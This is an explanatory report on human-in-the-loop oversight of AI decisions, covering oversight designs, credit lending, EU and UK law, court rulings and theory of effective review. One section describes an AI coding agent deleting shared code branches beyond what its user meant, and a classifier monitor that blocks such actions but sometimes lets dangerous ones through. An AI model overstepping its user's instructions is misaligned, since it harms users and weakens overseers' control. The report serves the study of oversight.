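# Human-in-the-loop design for AI decisions, and whether it can keep the benefits of face-to-face deliberation

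## What a human in the loop is for, and what people gain by meeting in person

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. In many of these systems a person, called the "human in the loop", must approve the machine's proposal before it takes effect. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), in fields from energy to defence surveillance, described this arrangement as the current default, and many expected to loosen it as confidence in the systems grew.

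For example, a person claiming a welfare benefit used to meet a benefits officer in person, explain her circumstances and answer questions before the officer decided. Now an AI system scores the claim from an online form and government records. An officer sees the score and a recommendation on a screen and clicks to approve, without meeting the claimant.

Both versions involve a human, but the second officer works from a screen instead of meeting the claimant. This raises the questions of how many wrong decisions she stops, what she and the claimant lose by not meeting, and whether a video call, a chat window or an AI go-between can restore any of it.

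### In, on and over the loop

The officer is in the loop if no decision on the claim can go out until she acts. She is on the loop if the system grants and refuses claims by itself while she watches a dashboard and can step in. When she goes to lunch, claims pile up if she is in the loop, but decisions keep going out if she is on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes the same distinction in causal terms. The process cannot produce a decision without the person in the loop, while a person on the loop can change a decision that would otherwise happen anyway. On their account, someone whose sign-off is compulsory is still in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become.

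A person over the loop decides whether the agency uses the system at all, for which claims, and within what limits, such as no automatic refusals for families with children. She does not handle or watch individual claims. The phrase is less settled than the other two. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, describe a similar role, a "human in command" who has ultimate authority over a system, but in their example a researcher approves individual predictions. Baum and Laux treat limits set in advance as an "anticipatory" kind of on-the-loop control, provided someone can inspect the results and revise the limits.

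One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. Writers also define the positions differently. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone able to intervene in a particular decision as "in" the loop, including people whom others would describe as "on" it. So knowing that a system has a human in the loop isn't enough to know what happens if that person does nothing.

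### Where the idea came from

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) tentatively trace the idea of a human in the loop to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's diagrams of remotely operated machines. The loop in these diagrams is a control circuit, where sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions to motors. A human operator is in the loop when the circuit extends to them.

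In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank proposed "levels of automation", a scale running from full human control to full machine control. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. In a widely cited later version, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Although these levels are adjacent on a ten-level scale, Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind. They seem right, because at level 6 the computer treats silence as approval.

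Writers on weapons policy adopted this vocabulary. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that fire by themselves while an operator can override them (on the loop), and those that need no human at all (out of the loop). A US Defense Department directive of the same year used the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for the middle group (Human Rights Watch, 2013). But Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the person on the loop had so little chance to supervise it that she was effectively absent. It also quoted the military writer Peter Singer on an American system for shooting down rockets and mortar rounds, whose operator had half a second to overrule it.

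Data protection law approached the problem from the perspective of the person affected by the decision. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, dates France's first law against automated decision-making to 1978, the same year engineers proposed the levels of automation. European Union law has restricted significant decisions based solely on automated processing since 1995.

The phrase "human in the loop" has two other uses that cause confusion. Machine-learning researchers use it for people who label examples or rate outputs to help train a model, rather than check its decision on someone's claim. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this tradition alongside those of aviation and weapons. Programmers now also use the phrase for AI agents that write and run code. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found a human approval step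 in 36% of the set-ups in a public collection, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, visible to outsiders or aimed at a live system.

Wilson and colleagues would drop the "human in the loop" metaphor for decision systems. A decision on a benefit claim does not routinely feed back into the sources of its data, so there is no loop. They think the phrase mainly helps suppliers sound safe, which they call "humanwashing". Their complaint is fair, but the phrase is probably too common to get rid of.

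### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs that lawmakers might want a human in the loop to do, and complain that lawmakers rarely say which they want. Four of these jobs matter most to whether human-in-the-loop design can keep the benefits of face-to-face deliberation.

The most obvious purpose of a human in the loop is to catch errors. Michigan's MIDAS system, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims, closely resembles the benefit example. It sent questionnaires to the online mailboxes of people it flagged, many of whom never checked them. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking their tax refunds and wages, with no human involved. An audit later found that 93% of these fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The comparison is loose, since the cases that reached a reviewer may have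 differed from the others. But even if human review accounts for the whole difference, reviewers still approved accusations that were wrong nearly half the time. Michigan settled the resulting lawsuit by promising to involve a human in every fraud determination, which is roughly how the cases with the 44% error rate had been handled.

A reviewer may also have information that the machine lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that a blood transfusion is available. The estimate is sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse a transfusion, and a doctor who knows this can correct for it. In the benefit office, the missing fact might be that a deposit in the claimant's bank account was a loan from her sister, not income.

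A human in the loop can also take responsibility for a decision. It is reasonable to hold the officer to account if she has the power, information and time to decide. If she lacks them, she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she could not control. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen known instances in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control to the driver less than a second before a crash.

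The fourth job is to hear the person affected. Some lawyers argue that a machine's decision on a serious matter reduces a person to her data, and that a human decider shows respect simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues prefer a weaker version of this argument, that the human matters because she can consider the details of the case, give reasons and let the person contest the result. The officer at the screen could do the other three jobs, at least in part, but she cannot hear the claimant, who has no way of reaching her.

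Other roles on the list have less to do with the quality of the decision. A human can slow a system down, take over when it breaks, or keep a job that would otherwise disappear. A human can also be there to show that someone has acted on the risks of automation, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that this is why many humans are in the loop.

A nominal approval is a recorded sign-off that the officer would have given whether or not the proposal was right. Effective oversight is involvement that measurably reduces how often harmful outputs take effect, or how bad they are. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same test, and Baum and Laux conclude that a person who must click "approve" on every case can be fully in the loop without overseeing anything.

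An approval can become nominal without anyone intending it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence or to stop looking for other evidence, which can affect even an officer who believes she is checking. Another is approval fatigue, the decline in attention after many requests for approval, which Mitchell and colleagues describe among people who supervise AI agents.

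### What people are said to gain by meeting

Face-to-face here means physically present in the same place, so a video call does not count. Deliberation means weighing reasons together before a decision. Political theorists mostly use the term for discussion among citizens, often in a mini-public, a group usually chosen by lot that learns about an issue and discusses it before giving its views. The claimant and the officer deliberate on a smaller scale and unequally, because only the officer has the power to refuse.

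People who defend meeting in person claim at least five separate benefits for it:

- Each side can give reasons, ask about the other's and answer objections on the spot.
- Each can read the other's intentions from face, voice and hesitation. The officer judges whether the claimant is being straight with her, and the claimant judges whether the officer is listening or has already made up her mind.
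- Promises bind more tightly, in the sense that people keep them. An officer who has told someone across a desk that she will look into a missing payslip may find it harder to forget.
- People come to understand a view they oppose, well enough to state it in terms its holders would accept. They need not agree with it.
- The losing side accepts an outcome it dislikes, because it had its say and saw how the decision came about.

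A process may keep some of these benefits and lose others. Writing conveys reasons well, perhaps better than speech does, but it doesn't convey hesitation. Acceptance is also not always a benefit, since a claimant may come to accept a refusal that was wrong.

The reform of kidney allocation in the United States shows why people value a hearing, and how long it can take to give them one. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe the reform in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Patients and doctors objected to the old rules for ranking people on the waiting list, and public consultations invited everyone affected to take part. The reform took 20 years, and the new formula, which had ten variables, won wide praise from doctors and patient groups. "People were heard," wrote the scholar David Robinson. But we can't tell how much of the praise was due to the hearing, because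 a better formula might have won praise however it came about.

Careful deliberation takes time, which limits how widely it can be used. The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between including as many people as possible, giving each an equal voice, and having them think an issue through. A vote achieves the first two, while a well-run meeting achieves equality and careful thought, but only for a roomful of people. A benefits agency faces the same limit if an officer has to spend an hour on every claim.

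This explains the interest in digital intermediaries, meaning any technology that carries an exchange between people, from text chat and video to AI. An AI mediator moderates a group's discussion or drafts statements of common ground for it. An AI delegate argues, negotiates or decides on one person's behalf. In the mediator that Tessler and colleagues examine, participants send their opinions to the AI, which proposes a group statement, and they reply with criticisms. They can reach common ground without communicating directly with each other. It is an open question whether they also gain the other things on the list.

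None of the lists includes "trust" as a single item, because the word covers three things. Interpersonal trust is trust in the other people taking part, such as a claimant's belief that the officer is honest. Process trust is trust in the procedure, for instance in a rule that a different officer rehears every appeal. Institutional trust is trust in the body that runs the procedure, here the agency. A claimant can easily trust the officer but not the agency, or trust neither and still rely on the appeal. An AI mediator raises a new problem of process trust, because participants need grounds for believing that its statement follows fairly from what they wrote. Tessler and colleagues discuss this problem at length. Studies often measure only one of the three kinds of trust, and a gain in one is not evidence of a gain in the others.

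### Why a good check and a good exchange are different things

Suppose the officer at the screen notices that the system has counted the same wage payment twice. She corrects the error without speaking to the claimant, who gets her money. Now suppose the officer meets the claimant instead, listens patiently and explains the rules, and the claimant goes home accepting the refusal. The meeting went well by the standards of deliberation, but the refusal still rests on the double-counted wage because neither of them thought to check it.

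An agency can therefore improve one and neglect the other, and a study of one is not evidence about the other. But the two sometimes overlap. Only the claimant can explain that the deposit was a loan, so the officer finds the error by hearing her. A conversation also gives the officer information to compare with the score. An officer who knows the claimant only through the scoring screen has little else to judge by. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could have reached their judgement independently from people whose judgement depends on what the system shows them, and warn that this dependence weakens the independence that checking requires.

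The evidence on both questions comes in several kinds, each with different limits. Laws, court rulings and product documents establish what an organisation must do, or says it does, but not whether its reviewers do it. Theoretical work can show what a check could achieve under stated assumptions, but not how tired an officer gets in practice. In experiments on reviewers, researchers know which outputs are wrong, so they can calculate a catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that a reviewer stops. Random assignment, in these experiments and in those on meetings, lets researchers determine what caused a difference. However, the sessions are short, the stakes are low, and the participants will never need anything from each other again. Operating records cover real officers with real claims. They usually show how often an officer overrode the machine, but much less often whether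 she was right to, and they omit errors that nobody noticed. Case reports can follow a single failure step by step but cannot show how common it is, because investigators write up disasters more readily than routine operations. Surveys and hearing records capture whether people felt that someone had listened to them. That feeling is close to trust itself, but a claimant can have it even when the decision was wrong.

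## Laws, court rulings and product documents: how the human is put into the process

An agency can have an officer click "approve" on every benefit claim, send her only the doubtful ones, or have her hear from claimants after the system has refused them. Each arrangement gives her different information at a different moment, so she misses different mistakes in each.

### Six designs

In the most familiar design, the officer must approve every action. The system shows her its proposed decision on each claim, with whatever supporting material its designers chose, and she can approve, refuse or amend it. A person sees every decision, but the number of requests grows with the number of claims. Because she sees them one at a time, a request to suspend a payment may look reasonable even if it is the fortieth that morning to rest on the same faulty rule.

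Approving a plan moves her decision earlier. The system first lists every step it proposes: check the payslips, write to the employer, and suspend the payment if no answer comes in ten days. She sees the steps together and can remove the suspension before anything starts. She makes one considered decision instead of dozens of small ones. But a plan cannot cover what the system has yet to discover, and someone still has to check that the system follows the plan.

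Under deferral, the machine decides the clear cases and passes the others to a human officer, usually when its score falls in an uncertain middle range. The officer gets fewer files, more time for each, and often full authority to decide, but she never sees the errors the machine makes in cases it scored as clear.

A second reader judges the same case without knowing the first reader's answer, and the case gets a closer look if they disagree. One of the two readers can be the machine. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen, in *Trustworthy AI*, propose something like this for public administration, with people and software working in parallel and neither seeing the other's answer. The officer would see the claim but not the software's score, so the score could not sway her. However, she would have to make a full decision on every claim the agency checks this way, which removes much of the saving that led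 it to buy the software.

An officer who is "on the loop" monitors the system through totals, alerts and perhaps a sample of cases, and can pause it or reverse its decisions. She may notice that refusals have doubled overnight, which nobody reading single files would see, but by then some claimants have already gone without their money.

With appeal after the decision, nobody looks at a case until the person affected objects. The reviewer then sees the decision, the file and the claimant's account, and can overturn the result. This is the only one of the six designs that the claimant starts, and the only one that routinely gives her a hearing. It fails if she doesn't know there is anything to object to, as happened to people in Michigan whose fraud questionnaires sat unread in online mailboxes.

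### A loan at a German bank

Consumer lending in Germany combines several of these designs. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, reconstructed the process for loans of up to about a million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders.

A customer applies for a loan online or at a branch. The bank's system rates her using the bank's records of her income, spending and account history, along with a score from a credit agency, usually SCHUFA. It then shows the front-desk adviser a traffic light. Green means that the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means that the adviser should reject it. Yellow means that the system has no clear recommendation, so the adviser calls in a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and decides largely independently of the system. Banks call this the "four-eyes"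 principle. It is closer to deferral than to independent double reading, because the analyst sees only the yellow cases.

How much the adviser may decide is less clear. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a plain-language summary from the same research institute, HIIG, says she has no authority where the light is green or red, except in special cases. The longer paper says front-desk staff have a mandate to override the system. Both probably describe the same practice, in which she can't overrule a red light just because she disagrees with it, but can take an unusual case out of the system and have somebody process it by hand.

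One banker recalled a mortgage for parents on parental leave, which he had thought impossible until a colleague told him to do it manually. Another described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. An adviser at a branch can ask about such circumstances, but a third expert complained that online application forms have no free-text field where a customer could explain them.

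The loan from the claimant's sister illustrated this same overlap between checking and hearing. Züger and colleagues count personal contact among the factors that shape the adviser's decisions, because it helps her prevent input errors and recognise cases that the rules do not fit. They warn that as applications move online, applicants will have to do this work themselves. The study doesn't measure how often an adviser saves a good application from rejection, or whether those loans get repaid. It relies on interviews, many of them with people who had reason to value their own expertise.

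Discretion also hurt some customers. One adviser described colleagues in the credit department who turned down a sound business because the bank had once had a default in that sector. Staff may also take more risks if their bonus depends on the volume of lending rather than on accurate forecasts. Several people who used the system every day called it AI, while managers explained that it ran on fixed if-then rules. Advisers who overestimate the system will find it hard to judge when to bypass it.

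### Claude Code

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on the user's behalf. Originally it asked the user to approve or decline each command or file change before going ahead. The user could also write rules that let certain commands through, or switch the prompts off. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise, while large business customers still had to opt in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by saying that many users approved by reflex, and that an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did in the company's own experiment. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

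Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering account, describes which actions need approval. Claude Code can read and search files, and edit those inside the project folder, without approval. The user can review the edits afterwards through version control, the software that records every change. Almost all other actions, including most system commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that stands in for the human approver.

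The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks the action again with longer reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, this second check cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it also increased the number of dangerous actions that got through.

The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's attempted actions, but none of the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not sway the classifier toward a bad decision. Human reviewers rarely get this protection, since designers often show them the machine's recommendation along with its reasons.

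In one incident that Anthropic uses as an example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project), and the agent began deleting the copies on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user gets her approval prompts back. If the agent is running unattended, the program shuts down instead. Anthropic designed the check never to approve a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

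This is a form of deferral, but the bank's yellow light comes on when the system is unsure about a case, whereas Claude Code's fallback depends on the number of refusals. A dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows adds nothing to that count, and the user never hears of it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That seems sensible, but it has the user approving each action again in the cases where an inattentive click would do the most harm.

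Users can also have the agent present a plan before it starts, which remains a separate step. A user who reads the plan closely and then lets auto mode run is mostly out of the loop after that first review.

### What the law requires, and from when

Legislators have concentrated on decisions such as benefits claims, where a careless official can leave someone else unable to pay rent, rather than on tools like Claude Code, where a careless user mainly endangers her own work or her employer's.

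Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article therefore encourages organisations to have a human approve decisions beforehand, and requires something like an appeal when they don't. Züger and colleagues note that, as a side effect, organisations have added people to automated processes as a formality, so that their decisions don't count as "solely" automated.

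The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that this turned a general prohibition with exceptions into a permission with safeguards. The new text defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The British data protection regulator, the ICO, spells out what "meaningful" means in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

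- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the result;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

For human involvement to be meaningful, someone should review every decision about a person before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks, designing the system and typing in the data don't count. A personnel manager is meaningfully involved if she reviews the clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness, but there is no meaningful involvement when a bank sets credit limits automatically and has someone look only if a customer complains.

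Under this test, monitoring and appeal cannot make a decision count as human, however well a person does them. With deferral, only the decisions passed to a person would count.

The test can also remove a person's right to be heard. Article 22's right to put one's point of view, like the equivalent British safeguard, applies only to solely automated decisions. If a competent officer reviews a claim on screen without ever contacting the claimant, the claimant loses the right to be heard that a fully automated refusal would have given her. Other law, such as the ordinary rules on benefit appeals, may still give her that right. But the privacy rules treat human review as a substitute for hearing the person, although the two serve different purposes.

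Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a modest demand because an overseer can know about the bias and still be subject to it. Slosser and colleagues, writing about the draft Act in 2023, objected that nothing in such an arrangement makes good decisions more likely, since a person can wrongly override a machine as easily as wrongly trust it.

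Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where such matches matter a great deal, if they consider it disproportionate. The rule resembles the second-reader design, but both people start from the machine's match, so it may influence them both even if they judge it independently of each other.

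No part of Article 14 is binding yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it along with the other rules for high-risk systems.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | In force |
| Articles 22A to 22D (UK) | In force since 5 February 2026, for decisions from that date |
| AI Act Article 14, stand-alone systems, e.g. for hiring or credit | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
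| AI Act Article 14, AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards are missing. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one relevant standard, on quality management. Systems for public authorities, such as the benefits agency's, may have even longer to comply. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley, gives their deadline as 2 August 2030, although the Parliament says the Act will take full effect in 2028. The 2030 date may still cover only public-sector systems already in use before the main rules began to apply, as it did in the Act as originally passed.

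The British rules are in force, but their meaning is not settled either. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. In *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, the law firm Kennedys advises clients to watch for secondary legislation that defines "meaningful". The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

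### How courts recognise a token review

Judges have had to decide what counts as human involvement without waiting for such definitions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after accusing them of fraud. The drivers wanted Uber to explain its decisions, and their claim largely depended on whether those decisions were solely automated. Uber answered that a risk team in Cracow had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case, the court held that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than a "purely symbolic act".

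Uber lost on this point because it could not show what the people in Cracow had contributed. The court did not find that they were careless or wrong about the drivers. A company that relies on human reviewers therefore needs a record of what they looked at and what they changed. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court also refused to let Uber keep the explanation secret as a business matter. The law firm BDK Advokati concludes that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. One of the four drivers whose requests the firm discusses did not win, because the evidence did not persuade the court.

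Drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, had brought a similar case. Their lawyer told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, the initial ruling was the first to find workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22. On appeal, the drivers sought information about Ola's "fraud probability score", its earnings profiles and its allocation of journeys. Across the Uber and Ola appeals, the court treated deactivations, fraud scores, ride assignments, price setting and driver ratings as automated decisions. Some of these happen thousands of times a day, and no company could have a person review each one.

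In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered a process in which one company calculated a score and another made the decision. SCHUFA calculated credit scores and lenders decided on loans, so SCHUFA could say it made no decisions, while a lender could say its decisions were human. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Züger and colleagues read the ruling as also covering the lender, so that a process remains automated if an employee merely accepts a recommendation. Their reading goes slightly beyond the question before the court, but it fits the court's reasoning.

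In the German bank, the analyst's reassessment of a yellow case from the file looks legally safe on either reading. Simply passing a red light on to the customer at the front desk does not look safe, at least where SCHUFA's score produced it. Between these cases, it is hard to say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". An officer who follows a score in 95% of cases may be deferring to it, or she may be reaching the same conclusions herself because the score is good.

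Regulators have also pursued cases in which no human reviewed the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber disputes this, and said in a Reuters report carried by Euronext that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

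All these tests concern the reviewer's authority, her information, when she reviews the decision and the evidence that she used her powers, but they don't measure what share of wrong decisions she stops. An officer could meet every item on the ICO's list and keep excellent records while still letting most errors through.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The American researcher Ben Green built a wider argument on this gap in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green found that nearly all of them assume, without examining the assumption, that people can oversee algorithms. He concluded from the research on human judgement that people mostly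 can't.

His second objection is that such policies do harm as well as failing to help. An agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend if it can answer every doubt by pointing to the officer who makes the final decision. When the tool goes wrong, the officer takes the blame, while the supplier and the managers who bought the tool escape it. Michigan's promise of a human in every fraud determination is a fair example, because its reviewers had already approved many wrong accusations.

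Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it in the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would move the burden of proof from the officer at the end of the process to the agency at the start. Voters and councillors may be no better than an officer at spotting a faulty model, but they would be judging test results instead of one claim at a time.

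American states have kept the human reviewer while adding some of this scrutiny. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes how states such as Maryland and Texas are combining review duties with impact assessments and inventories of the systems in use. Spatola fears that states will assume a person is exercising judgement just because one is present, and wants agencies to test whether their staff can still detect failures after working for a long time with a system that is usually right. These tests would supply some of the evidence Green asks for, and agencies could run them without waiting for a new approval procedure.

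One reply to Green is that removing the duty to involve a human would leave affected people worse off. The Amsterdam drivers won their explanations partly because the law attached consequences to deciding without a real reviewer. Without that rule, Uber would not have needed to claim that staff in Cracow had reviewed the decisions. Advance approval also does little for a person when an otherwise sound system makes a mistake in their case. The claimant whose loan from her sister was counted as income needs someone who can change the decision, even if her city council examined the software thoroughly two years earlier.

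The reply is right about appeals, but it only partly answers Green's proposal. He objects to making the reviewer the main safeguard, and his scheme would still allow human oversight where an agency can show that it works. The duty to have someone approve every decision is harder to defend on these grounds, because a nominal approval does little for the claimant.

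## Theory of the human check: what a reviewer needs and how much a check can stop

An officer's approval protects the claimant only if the officer can recognise a wrong decision and stop it. How often she does so depends on her working conditions, how rare errors are, and which errors other checks have already caught.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has four things:

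- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would avert it.
- **Self-control:** she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly, with due regard for everyone it affects.

The benefits officer's screen has a button for refusing or amending the system's proposal, which gives her causal power only if using it can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Her button is also a pseudo-option if a manager routinely reverses her changes. An unattractive option is still a real one, so she can override the score even if she must then write a report, though the report may deter her.

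Lacking a meaningful choice may also affect how knowledgeable people feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

Epistemic access is the officer's weakest point. She needs only the facts that would change the decision, but her screen doesn't show that the deposit from the claimant's sister was a loan. The risk score can also bias her reading of the rest of the file, because someone who sees a high score first tends to notice the facts that fit it.

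A reviewer needs self-control, which includes being able to keep her mind on the job. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight fails if the work is so dull that an ordinary person's attention wanders. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

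The officer may want to treat claimants fairly, but her agency may also judge her by how many claims she clears. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must both prevent unfairness in hiring and invite only the candidates who look best on paper. In both cases, the second duty can crowd out the first even if the person is neither lazy nor malicious.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An officer who lacks any of the three conditions for responsibility risks becoming a "moral crumple zone".

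The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. The conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing why a check is weak than for measuring how strong it is. Measuring its strength requires looking at outcomes, as the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), also does when it defines effective oversight.

### Bainbridge's argument about practice

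Automation can also take away abilities the officer once had. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to people. They also expect an operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

People keep a skill by using it, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may no longer have the skill to take over. She also has to act when something has already gone wrong, which usually takes more skill than normal running, and she lacks a current sense of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

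Bainbridge wrote, citing experiments on vigilance, that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm must monitor for rare faults, and then asked who would notice if the alarm failed. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

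If the company installed the system because it made better decisions than the operator, she can't check those decisions by making them again herself. She can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge argued that if human judgement was inadequate for the task, the company has given her an impossible job.

Benefit claims move more slowly than chemical processes, so an officer can usually put a file aside and think. The half-hour limit also matters less for someone reading separate cases than for someone watching a dashboard. But the argument about practice applies to benefit claims almost unchanged. An officer who interviewed claimants for ten years has learned what an odd but honest case looks like, while a successor who has only seen scores has had no chance to learn it. Bainbridge had the same worry about the plants of her day, where former manual operators did the monitoring with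 skills the next generation would not have.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The benefits agency could similarly have its officers decide some claims from scratch every week, including conducting the interview. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice from real faults.

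### Why an approval rate proves little

An agency cannot tell from approval rates alone whether its reviewers are paying attention. Suppose a system makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and a reviewer rejects 30. If she is good, her 30 rejections include all 10 dangerous requests. If she rejects at random, each dangerous request has a 3% chance of being rejected, so she catches 0.3 on average and none about three times in four.

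| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 97% | 10 | 20 | 980 |
| Random | 97% | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | about 961 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 990 |

The good reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate. Counting correct decisions is even more misleading, because the reviewer who approves everything gets the highest score.

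To tell them apart, the agency needs to know which requests were dangerous. It can re-examine past decisions, or plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", and see who catches them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time per request while approving just as many, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These measures track signs of attention rather than errors caught, and an officer who knows that her manager is timing her can leave a file open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people can game such measures and that the tracking is a form of workplace surveillance.

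### Sensitivity, threshold and rare errors

Real reviewers fall between the good reviewer and the random one. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, describes them with two numbers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it for human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

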